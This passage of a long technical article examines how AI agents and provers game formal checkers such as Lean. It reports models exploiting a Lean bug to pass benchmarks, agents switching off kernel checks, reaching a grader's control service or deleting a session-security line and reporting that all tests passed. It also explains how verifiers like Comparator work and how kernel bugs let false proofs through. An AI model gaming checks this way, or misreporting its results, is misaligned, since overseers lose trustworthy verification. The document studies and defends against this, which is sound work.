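The bug clearly improved the small model's benchmark results. According to forum members, DeepSeek revised the paper in mid-2025 and acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. The evidence strongly suggests, but does not confirm, that the model also earned rewards this way during training. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version, said that its grader relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new version's grader should work the same way. Xin had never seen `apply?`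 in the older model's proofs. If the new model was trained with a grader that relied on those warnings, every proof that exploited the bug earned full reward.

The bug had little effect on the headline scores. The maintainer of PutnamBench rechecked the 49 proofs credited to the large model, and all passed. He lowered the score to 47 only because mistakes in two problem statements made the problems too easy. On miniF2F, members checked 439 published solutions and found one that exploited the bug. The revised paper says that the large model didn't show this behaviour, but the faulty miniF2F proof probably came from it. DeepSeek removed that proof from the release and reduced the large model's count on that part of the benchmark by one.

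GasStationManager argued that training of this kind rewards a model for breaking its checker and doesn't alert anyone when the model succeeds. One proposed safeguard was to mix false theorems into the training problems, so that an accepted "proof" of one would reveal a fault. Rute replied that a model might not attempt an obviously false statement. GasStationManager also asked two general-purpose models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, to read the faulty miniF2F proof without running Lean. Both identified the `apply?` line as a problem, but they also rejected a valid proof of another theorem because they couldn't follow its tactics.

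## Independent re-checking of Lean proofs

DeepSeek's grader relied on Lean's messages, which a bug could hide. A stronger grader rechecks the finished proof separately from the code that produced it, without relying on those messages.

There are now many AI-written proofs to check this way. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models. About 45% came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such code. A month after the release, nobody had systematically run the tests the post recommends, though its author saw no reason to expect failures. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

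Reading the proofs is no alternative to re-checking them, because formal proofs can be too long to read. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people needed about 20 work-years to write the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

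### The four checks in Lean's manual

The Lean Language Reference describes four checks, from weakest to strongest. It recommends always using the strongest, Comparator, for proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. An older version of the reference gave only proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions as examples of high-risk uses. The current version adds unaligned AI.

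| Check | What goes in | What it computes | What it newly rules out | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | An open file | Whether the kernel accepts this theorem's proof, given everything the file imports | Unfinished proofs, `sorry` in this theorem, honest bugs in tactics | The imported files, every axiom, the meaning of the statement |
| `#print axioms` | A theorem's name | Every axiom behind the theorem and its lemmas | `sorry` in a lemma, declared axioms, native evaluation | The honesty of the imported files, the meaning of the statement |
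| `lean4checker` | The compiled project | A second kernel check of the stored proofs | Theorems that entered the project without passing the kernel | The format of the compiled files, the machine that built them, the meaning of the statement |
| Comparator | A challenge file, a submission and a list of permitted axioms | Whether the submission proves the challenge's theorem, using only those axioms | Altered statements and definitions, malicious code in the build | The challenge file, the sandbox, Comparator itself, at least one of the kernels |

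In the earlier example that "proved" 2 is at most 1, `#print axioms main_result` would list `sorryAx`. That list is reliable only if nothing has tampered with the Lean process that prints it. The forum thread *FRO's new verifier* (Rute and Böving, 2025) discusses known exploits, including one that used a bug in `#print axioms` to make it report no axioms for a proof that had some. A submission can also run code that changes what Lean's commands do.

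The axiom list can change for harmless reasons too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Under the latest Lean release, the lists for eight theorems included `Classical.choice`, which the site's pages had not mentioned. In the example the audit analyses, the file was the same, but Lean 4.36 filled in one step from a different part of its library. Such a change would cause a false alarm in a grader that compares the output with a saved list, but not in one that permits all three standard axioms.

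`lean4checker` reads the declarations stored in the compiled files that Lean writes when it builds a project, and rechecks them with the kernel. It should have caught the Terminal-Bench 3 agent that turned off the kernel check, because that setting affected only the original build. It would not have caught DeepSeek's false proofs, because the dropped theorems never reached the compiled file.

A determined attacker can also get around `lean4checker`. It assumes the compiled files are well formed, but a submission could write a corrupted one. Building the submission runs its code, and if that code compromises the machine, no later check on that machine can be trusted.

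### How Comparator works

The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, built Comparator to judge AI entries in a series of mathematics competitions. It requires a challenge file from someone the grader trusts. For the earlier task about seventh powers, the file could be:

```lean
theorem no_sevenths (x y z : Nat) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) :
    x ^ 7 + y ^ 7 ≠ z ^ 7 := by
  sorry
```

The `sorry` marks the proof that the submission has to supply. A configuration file names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, gives the steps:

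1. Comparator builds the challenge file and exports its contents.
2. It builds the submission in a sandbox, where the submission's code can read files but can write to little more than the project's build directory.
3. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the submission's definitions, statements and proof terms as data.
4. Outside the sandbox, Comparator compares the submitted theorem's statement with the one in the challenge file. It also compares every definition on which the statement depends, directly or indirectly.
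5. It rejects the submission if the proof depends on an axiom that isn't on the list.
6. It runs the exported submission through Lean's kernel and any other kernels that the grader has selected.

A submission that assumes Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom fails at step 5. One that redefines `^` to make the statement trivial fails at step 4, because the symbol no longer refers to the same definition. A theorem that Lean silently dropped, as in DeepSeek's case, also fails at step 4, because the exported data contains no theorem of that name. Unlike a word search, these checks don't depend on how the agent spelled anything.

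The export step protects Comparator from the submission. Henrik Böving, who wrote the tool, explained that compiled Lean files contain memory addresses that a program uses without checking, so an attacker could craft a file that takes over any program that loads it. Comparator loads only the exported data. If a crafted file takes over the exporter, the attacker can only send Comparator bad data, which must still pass the later steps. Böving said the checking logic is 176 lines long, excluding the safeguards around it.

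The comparison in step 4 requires the same expression, not just one that Lean could show to be equivalent. An honest submission can therefore fail if its imports differ from the challenge file's and cause Lean to fill in an implicit part of the statement differently.

Comparator greatly reduces what a person has to read. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) used two AI agents to settle a commutative algebra problem that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. One agent found a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and the other translated it into Lean and filled gaps in both that proof and the published work it relied on. The Lean version passed Comparator, so mathematicians can accept the result without following the proof, as long as the formal statement and its definitions match Anderson's question.

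Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, got a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture through all six kernel checks in Comparator's online version. Compiling the submission on the same machine before running Comparator is also unsafe, because the submission's code could rewrite the challenge file.

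Many AI-generated proofs come without a challenge file. Jason Rute suggested extracting one automatically from the finished project, so that people would have to read only the statement and its definitions. Böving called this an easy trap, because Comparator has to trust the challenge file, which would then come from the untrusted source. As an alternative, Rute proposed that someone independently restate the theorem and use the submitted proof to prove the new version.

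A challenge can also ask for an answer along with a proof. For example, it might leave a blank for "true" or "false" and ask for a proof that a conjecture is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. A submission could fill the blank with the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this because the axioms, types and proof all pass its checks. The tool's page therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a submission fills in a definition.

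### SafeVerify and LeanParanoia

GasStationManager's SafeVerify, which is older than Comparator, also compares a submission with a trusted file. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool runs both compiled files through the kernel, then checks that every theorem and definition in the trusted file has a counterpart with the same name and type in the submission. It permits only the three standard axioms. It also rejects functions that Lean marks as `partial`, because such a function could loop forever and still have the required type, as with the endless loop in Verus.

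SafeVerify reads compiled files directly, and by default it doesn't recheck the libraries they import. It is still useful for auditing published results because it has versions for the old Lean releases that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover used. PutnamBench's maintainers have used it to verify some of the solutions on their leaderboard.

LeanParanoia doesn't need a trusted challenge file, so it can examine a proof that never had one. It lists the proof's axioms, reruns the kernel and looks for known exploits, such as replacing a function's compiled code. It also searches the source for suspicious patterns, including local changes to notation, though these can have legitimate uses. Without a trusted statement, it can't establish that the author proved the right theorem. Reservoir's *LeanParanoia* warns that the tool can't guarantee soundness and recommends checking critical proofs against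 a trusted challenge.

### A leaderboard that uses only Comparator

Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization, lean-eval, counts a problem as solved if and only if Comparator accepts the submission. Reservoir's *Lean Eval* describes a separate workspace for each problem. The solver writes the proof in `Submission.lean` and can add helper files, but may not edit four others: the challenge, the configuration, the build settings and a short bridge file that points Comparator to the solver's theorem. Both Lean's own kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, must accept the proof.

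The test program also guards against fake tools. Before starting Comparator, it removes the workspace from the list of places where the system looks for programs. Otherwise, the system could run a program from the submission that has the same name as the real checker.

Solvers may use three libraries that problem statements are not allowed to use. This limits how much code a statement can depend on, but some statements import Tau Ceti, which the Xena Project describes as an AI-generated library. Any Tau Ceti definition that a statement uses is part of the trusted base, and Comparator can't detect a mistake in it because the challenge and the submission would share that mistake.

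The submission service archives each entry before judging it, and each result includes the Lean version and the exact benchmark revision. If someone later finds a kernel bug, the maintainers can therefore recheck old solutions with a repaired kernel.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

People using AI models found a series of bugs in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean team released a fix on July 22. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that a malicious program could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator was not affected.

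The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was more serious because the bug it exploited worked even through Comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.

Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", produced with AI assistance, on July 25. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced the problem in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* to how the kernel handles a complicated kind of data type. When the kernel generated an auxiliary type, some parts of the original definition could disappear without being checked. A malformed expression in one of those parts was enough to prove anything. Lean normally catches such an expression before it reaches the kernel, but Kumar's proof ran code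 that sent the definition to the kernel directly.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour later and released a patched version the same day.

Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda. Nanoda did check the part of the proof that Lean's kernel skipped, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that the current version no longer had. The skipped part contained an expression that the old version wrongly accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

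Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and found several. The Lean team had fixed them all by August 1. More fixes followed on August 21, including one for a memory fault that an attacker could use to prove `False` on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a different kind of fault, which researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found in September while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. For an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code gave the whole text. This kind of mismatch makes native evaluation risky, and the researchers used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

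The editor showed blue ticks for that proof. The kernel was not at fault. `#print axioms` listed the native-evaluation axiom, so Comparator, allowing only its usual three axioms, would have rejected the proof. The Lean team fixed the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report, and the remaining mismatch within five days.

### How independent the kernels are

The usual defence against kernel bugs is to check a proof with several kernels, on the grounds that separate implementations are unlikely to share a bug. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical of this defence in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 30, 2026). He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, both the kernel and the independent checker had failed.

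De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, weakens this objection. Nanoda caught all the bugs Selsam found, and an up-to-date copy should have rejected the Collatz proof. But on August 21, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reported a false proof that both Lean's kernel and nanoda had accepted. The Lean team believed a third kernel, lean4lean, did not have the bug.

Checking a proof with several kernels protects much better against accidents than against attacks. Suppose each of two kernels has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly accepting a faulty proof. If those chances are independent, both accept it only once in a million cases. But an attacker can look for a bug in each kernel and combine the bugs in one proof, as Kumar's proof did. A second kernel may then only double the attacker's work. The bugs must also be compatible, which makes the attack harder, but maybe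 not much harder for an AI agent that can search for bugs with little effort.

The kernels are also less independent than their number suggests. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced that Lean 4.35 includes four extra kernels and an option, `--paranoid`, that runs all of them. The option also runs a version of the official kernel with stronger protection against memory corruption, which makes six checks in all. Lean4lean closely follows the official kernel's code and had the same bug in the Collatz case. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, share an algorithm because con-ron is a translation of con-leche. The six checks therefore come from roughly three designs.

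Con-leche is a Lean kernel that comes with a formal proof that its algorithm is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False` if the set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, such as the one behind the Collatz proof. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so confidence in con-leche still depends partly on the official kernel.

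The consistency proof doesn't cover the Lean compiler or the software con-leche needs to run. Con-ron addresses this by implementing the same algorithm in Rust, with a proof that the translation is faithful. A compiler bug would have to occur in both Lean and Rust to affect both kernels. Neither kernel is slow, and con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

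The largest AI-written proofs are much bigger than Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines. One project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura acknowledges that the current method of exporting a project to external kernels doesn't scale to that size. Even compiling such a project can be difficult. The Xena Project's post describes examining Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The author's computer ran out of memory, but the proof compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory that Anthropic then provided.

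In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture and a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Disproving it requires only one space that is topologically a four-dimensional sphere but has a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes a public build report in which Lean accepted the proof with only the standard axioms and no `sorry`. The formal proof uses a different method from the main paper, so it establishes the theorem without checking that paper's argument. It also doesn't cover the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many such spaces.

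### A bet on false proofs

Two formal-methods specialists bet $256 in 2026 on whether a false AI-generated proof would get past both Comparator and human experts. The specialist who bet that it would happen wins if someone publishes such a proof of a significant result within a year and the experts who examine it take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

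The argument for betting yes starts with reinforcement learning, in which models often learn to cheat. Lean is attractive to AI companies for this kind of training because it can check answers automatically. A model trained against Lean might therefore learn to exploit Lean's bugs, and one that also had to get past automated monitors might learn to deceive people.

The specialist on the other side, who writes code that extends Lean, agrees with much of this. He expects models to find more bugs and some models to cheat, but he doubts that a false proof would survive two days of expert attention. A proof that exploits a kernel bug must appear in the data that Comparator exports, which experts can examine without running any of the submission's code. Exploits also tend to be brittle. If somebody writes the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source, for example, Lean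 rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

Models can find kernel bugs when people ask them to. DeepSeek's small prover exploited a Lean bug without being asked, but that bug was in Lean's error reporting, and Comparator would have caught the false proofs. In December 2025, Rute wrote that AI had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far.

The bet concerns published proofs, which experts can check slowly, but training needs a much faster check. In the 2025 thread, Böving reported that Comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a recent proof, and guessed that training would need about a second or less. Otherwise, expensive hardware would sit idle during each check. A faster version could accept Mathlib's theorems without rechecking them, but Böving didn't want the official tool to have a weaker mode. Another forum member asked that any fast version at least have a different name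 to avoid confusion.

Rute agreed that the official tool should be the final check, but argued that developers also needed a fast tool. Without one, they could unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean. He gave the example of a model that turns the kernel off after being told that its proof passed the tactics but failed the kernel. If training rewards this, Comparator will reject the resulting proofs later, but the model will already have learned to bypass the kernel.

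## How often agents take the shortcut, and why

The best published estimate of how often models cheat on a formal checker comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that models using Verus cheated on 2% to 14% of tasks when they had no cheat checker to consult. The estimate covers three models and one verifier, and it counts both edits to the task and escape hatches as cheating. The other evidence consists of single cases, such as the disguised axiom on FormalQualBench, and counts that combine every kind of reward hacking.

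### The BenchShield runs

In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported on 456 recorded agent runs that they had collected to test BenchShield. Human annotators found reward hacking in 314 of them, or 69%. That rate applies only to this collection, though it sounds like a rate for agents in general because the paper describes the runs as drawn from more than 31,000 public ones on three benchmarks.

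The researchers selected runs with complete records (the task files, the agent's actions, the result and the grader's logs) rather than sampling at random. Each run's contributor proposed a label for it, and three annotators then reviewed it independently. Some of the exploits arose naturally, while in other runs someone had tried to provoke one.

| Benchmark | Public runs | Runs in the collection | Runs with reward hacking |
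|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3 | No total given | 383 | 252 (66%) |
| SkillsBench | 23,648 | 55 | 48 (87%) |
| ClawsBench | 7,834 | 18 | 14 (78%) |

SkillsBench, a set of varied agent tasks, and ClawsBench, which simulates office software, account for 31,482 public runs, practically all of the "more than 31,000". They supply only 73 of the 456 runs in the collection. Annotators confirmed reward hacking in 62 of those 73, or 0.2% of all runs on the two benchmarks. The true rate is at least that high, but nobody knows how much higher because the other 31,409 runs were not labelled. The remaining 383 runs in the collection came from automated checks by Terminal-Bench 3's maintainers, who have good reason to look for ways to cheat.

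The 69% also includes attempts that failed. One SkillsBench agent could not open a folder of reference answers, so it searched its sandbox and found an unprotected control service. It used the service to write its own answer into a folder it had no permission to change. The grader rejected the file and the run scored zero, but the attempt still counts as reward hacking. Luo and colleagues judge only runs that passed, so they would not have counted it.

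Most of the agents did honest work before trying an exploit. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Of the 314 runs, 80 contained more than one independent exploit.

Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of the 419 episodes involved disabling or silencing a checker. Their closest category, agents that gained control of something belonging to the grader, is one of the two most common on Terminal-Bench 3. But it also includes agents that replaced software packages or changed how the test environment loads code, so it doesn't give a rate for escape hatches.

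The Terminal-Bench 3 proof that got full marks by switching off Lean's kernel check belongs in this category. In the same run, the agent also tried to edit the saved build files but abandoned that attempt before submitting. Together, the two attempts suggest that the agent was looking for a way around the kernel and had not merely left a debugging option on.

### What a transcript leaves out

Any count of reward hacking depends on how reliably the detection method recognises it. BenchShield uses records from the benchmark's own infrastructure, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 144 cases, comprising reference solutions, guided honest runs and replayed exploits. It gave a verdict in 126 cases and was right in 121 of them, which is 96%, or 84% of all cases if its 18 abstentions count as misses. It wrongly flagged three honest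 runs and never labelled an exploit as clean.

For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 only the task, the agent's transcript and the result. On 40 runs, it labelled 36% correctly. By majority vote over three tries, it missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the runs without it. The two tests used different runs, so the gap between 96% and 36% is only a rough measure of how much the extra records help.

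Random guessing would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right, so missing information can't fully explain a score of 36%. The model's criteria for cheating probably differed from the annotators'. Whatever the reason, a published rate based on a model's reading of transcripts could be far too high or far too low.

### The incentive in numbers

Many coding and proof models learn partly by reinforcement learning with a checker as the grader. The model makes several attempts at the same task, the grader scores each one, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A popular family of methods, which includes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), judges each attempt against the others in its group:

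advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a proof. Two are honest proofs, three use an escape hatch, and eleven fail. If the grader gives a reward of 1 for any pass and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 5/16, or 0.3125, and the standard deviation is about 0.464. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.3125) ÷ 0.464, or about 1.48, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.67. The table compares this grader with one that gives 0 for an escape hatch and one that subtracts a point.

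| Attempts | Any pass earns 1 | Hatches earn 0 | Hatches earn −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest proofs | 1.48 | 2.65 | 1.91 |
| 3 escape hatches | 1.48 | −0.38 | −1.69 |
| 11 failures | −0.67 | −0.38 | 0.11 |

In the first column, training rewards escape hatches and honest proofs equally. Three of the five passing attempts use hatches, so hatches receive 60% of the reinforcement. Rejecting them nearly doubles the advantage of each honest proof, because fewer attempts in the group pass.

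In the second column, a caught hatch still gets the same reward as an honest failure. A model that can't find a proof therefore loses nothing by trying a hatch, and if the filter misses even one in twenty, trying one gets a higher reward on average than admitting failure. A penalty removes this incentive as long as the filter catches most hatches. The penalty also puts honest failures slightly above the group average.

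Harder tasks make the problem worse. If the two honest proofs had also failed, each hatch would have an advantage of 2.08 under a grader that rewards any pass, and the task would only train the model to use hatches. Under a grader that rejects hatches, all 16 rewards would be zero, and the task would have no effect because identical rewards give the model nothing to learn from. The rewards are also identical if all 16 attempts use a hatch and pass, so nothing in that group pushes the model back towards honest proofs.

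### Training against weak checkers

The arithmetic shows which behavior the incentive favors, but a real model may not adopt it. Three experiments from 2026 trained models against checkers with known faults. None involved suppressions, assumed lemmas or other escape hatches, and no published training experiment seems to isolate them.

The clearest positive result comes from logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a short rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A model can instead list the eastbound trains by name, which gives the right answer for every train in the puzzle but doesn't work for any other train.

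A weak verifier, which checks only the trains in the puzzle, accepts the list of names. The researchers' strict verifier renames all the trains and cars before checking, so a list of the old names fails but a real rule still works.

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, for about 500 steps each, changing only the verifier that set the reward. For the copy trained with the weak verifier, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak verifier's score kept climbing while the strict one's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

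The researchers also tested finished models on 1,000 puzzles each. Models that had not been through reinforcement learning with automatic checkers never used the shortcut, though the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. GPT-5 used it 4 times and the much smaller GPT-5 nano 368 times. Of the 498 shortcuts across all models, 458 came in the harder half of the puzzles, but this trend depends heavily on GPT-5 nano, a weak model that produced about three quarters of the shortcuts.

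Comparing models within one family avoids that last problem. Olmo 3 32B, which had been through this kind of training, never used the shortcut, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more of it, used the shortcut 13 times. GPT-5 mini's use of the shortcut rose from zero at low reasoning effort to 84 times at high effort. At high effort, it also solved many more hard puzzles without the shortcut.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and how to answer them before collecting the data. The study used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. With so few tests, some wrong programs pass, and the same ones pass every time. One group of models trained on the original tests and another on a stricter set of about 105 tests per problem.

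After 400 steps, the models trained on the weak tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower on new problems than those trained on the strict tests. The upper limit of the estimated difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen in advance as the largest acceptable difference. Wrong programs made up 14.5% of the rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is not a detectable increase. Two other model families showed no increase either, even in new runs of 800 steps, though for one of them the longer runs could easily have missed a modest rise.

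Training still gave the models an incentive to produce false passes. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, depending on the model family, every program that passed was wrong by the stricter tests, so training reinforced only false passes. But the models had made these mistakes before training. Zhang sampled the untrained models on 11 persistent kinds of error, and for 9 of them, the same wrong output made up at least as large a share of false passes as it did after training. Training seems to have preserved existing errors without teaching the models to look for more.

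Not all the programs counted as wrong were faulty. Zhang audited the 2,821 false passes in the main experiment and confirmed that 48% were faulty programs. In most of the others, the stricter tests were at fault or the program hit a time limit.

The two studies differ in model size and task, which may be enough to explain their different results. I would not put much weight on either study alone. They also differ in another way that matters for escape hatches.

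In the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce. By contrast, listing the trains by name works on every puzzle. Escape hatches are also reusable, because `sorry` or `# type: ignore` is the same few characters whatever the task. A model rewarded for using one in one proof can use it unchanged in the next. If that reasoning is right, Zhang's reassuring result is weak evidence about graders that accept hatches.

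The third experiment helps show when a weak checker does damage. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program can work out the true reasons exactly, so the researchers knew the real quality of every answer while training the model against faulty verifiers.

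One verifier checked whether the facts in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, but ignored irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite about eight facts when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. A verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every answer the maximum score, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Using another language model as the judge did no harm.

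Arunkumar and colleagues found that the padding verifier lowered the true score in all ten of their replication runs, clearly in seven, but the size of the loss varied and they could not explain why. Their verifiers did the most damage when they gave too much reward for something the model could easily produce. A proof grader that accepts `assume(false)` also gives too much reward for something easy to produce.

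### Tasks with no honest solution

An agent has the most to gain from a shortcut when nothing else can pass. Suppose a task requires a date function to print years with four digits, so that year 1 becomes "0001", but the test expects "001". No program can satisfy both, so the agent should report the contradiction.

This example comes from *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), which looked for such contradictions before any agent started work. It builds on earlier research with deliberately corrupted tests, in which agents commonly edited the tests or hard-coded the expected answers and seldom reported the conflict. The opening figure in *SpecGuard* shows a cheating rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate is presumably for corrupted tasks, where cheating is the only way to pass, so it doesn't show how often the model cheats in ordinary work.

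The shortcut can make software less secure. In one case, the task required the agent to keep a line of code that gives a user's session a new identifier, which stops an attacker from taking over the session with an identifier planted in advance. When a corrupted test conflicted with that line, the agent deleted the line and reported that all the tests passed.

SpecGuard uses three agents. The first reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a program in Lean. The second translates the tests into Lean without judging them. The third connects the two, and Lean checks whether the intended behaviour fails at least one test. If it does, this proves that the two translations conflict, but not that they are faithful. The researchers inspected 60 successful proofs by hand and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious.

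They tried the system on 349 corrupted tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues:

| Result with GPT-5.6 Sol | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% (51.1% with a proof) | 60.2% |
| Declared the task sound | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Reached no conclusion | 34.9% | 0% |
| Flagged an uncorrupted task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard missed far fewer conflicts than the judge but did not find more, because it returned "inconclusive" in about a third of cases, while the judge always gave a verdict. Some of those inconclusive results were correct, since 51 of the 349 corrupted tests concerned behaviour that the description never mentioned. With Claude Fable 5, Biyani and Dvijotham found 72.8% of the conflicts. Of 22 real contradictions from GitHub projects, SpecGuard found nine, proved eight of those nine, and reached no conclusion on twelve.

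A team could hold back every task that isn't clearly sound. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this would hold back about 92% of the corrupted tasks, but also about 24% of the good ones. The method applies to contradictions between descriptions and tests. The similar problem in proof tasks is false lemmas, like the five that Sonnet 4.5 found in Atmosphere.

### Agents told to keep trying

When a task is possible but too hard for an agent, what the agent does next depends partly on how the system treats giving up. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 341 Lean tasks from advanced mathematics, with a budget of $200 per task. An agent could end a run by reporting the task as solved or unsolved. If it reported failure before spending 10% of the budget, the system normally refused the report, replied "You have not worked hard enough on this problem yet," and told the agent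 to keep going until the solution built.

An agent could satisfy that last instruction literally by leaving a `sorry` in the proof, because a Lean file with a `sorry` still builds. But the original instructions forbade new axioms, changes to the theorem and any bypass of proof checking, and Comparator, which gave the final grade, would reject all of these.

In 835 runs, agents tried to surrender early and were refused, and in 118 of those they went on to produce a verified proof. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 12 of 13 such runs, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 41 of 199, and Claude Opus 4.8 in none of 134.

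The pressure produced few false claims of success. Of 2,969 final reports, 10 described a task as solved when the grader disagreed. That is under 1% of the failed runs, and in nearly all of those the agent gave up with money left. Arnal and colleagues don't say whether the 10 false reports involved escape hatches or ordinary mistakes. They say many frontier models tend to cheat, but they give no rate and did not compare cheating with and without the message. The 10 reports would also not include an agent that tried an escape hatch, saw that it would not be accepted and then reported failure. The low figure is encouraging, but it comes from a setting with a clear ban, a strict grader and the option to report failure.

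### Imitation, wording and reward

The simplest explanation for agents' use of escape hatches is that they imitate people. Public code contains many suppressions and casts, and a model trained on it learns both how to write them and when programmers tend to add them. Zhang's finding that errors predate reinforcement learning fits this account. Imitation does not easily explain the ninefold gap between agents and humans in Lee and colleagues' counts of `any`, unless the size of the changes accounts for most of it. It also doesn't explain why Helff and colleagues saw no shortcuts in models trained on human text but not against a checker.

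Another possibility is that agents follow their instructions, but the instructions are badly worded. An instruction to make the type check pass doesn't rule out `@ts-ignore`. If wording were the main cause, a clear ban should almost end the behaviour. The AutoformBench results are consistent with that. So is the Bun port, where stubs disappeared within hours of a new rule, although reviewing agents were enforcing it. Yang and colleagues' models may be a counterexample, if the run without the checker kept the ban.

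Wording also can't explain why agents behave differently on the same task. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. Zheng and colleagues describe two runs that earned full marks: in one, the agent worked out the matches from the records, and in the other, the agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository and reformatted them.

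The remaining explanation is that training rewards a pass, so models learn to get one however they can. This accounts best for the results on logic puzzles, where changing only the verifier created or removed the shortcut. It also fits a Terminal-Bench 3 run in which the agent had to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The agent's program rewrote the robot's description so that its parts weighed almost nothing, which lets nearly any movement pass the physics check. A note in the code called the altered robot model "checker-friendly". A later revision left the movement unchanged and corrected a file path so that the tampering would work during grading. Neither a copied habit nor a vague instruction explains that revision well. A prompt to look for exploits would explain it, and the collection includes runs with such prompts.

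For proofs and benchmark tasks, reward is the strongest of the three explanations. The case is weaker for everyday type and lint suppressions, where no experiment has varied the training and imitation may be enough to explain the behavior. The timing of the BenchShield exploits doesn't settle whether the cause is reward or imitation. Turning to a shortcut after honest work has failed looks like pursuing a reward, but human programmers also tend to add suppressions late, when passing the checker is the only step left.

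## Finding escape hatches in a code change

The gate that an agent's work must pass can check for escape hatches as well as errors, whatever the agent's reason for using one. The methods range from a simple text search to a full review.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
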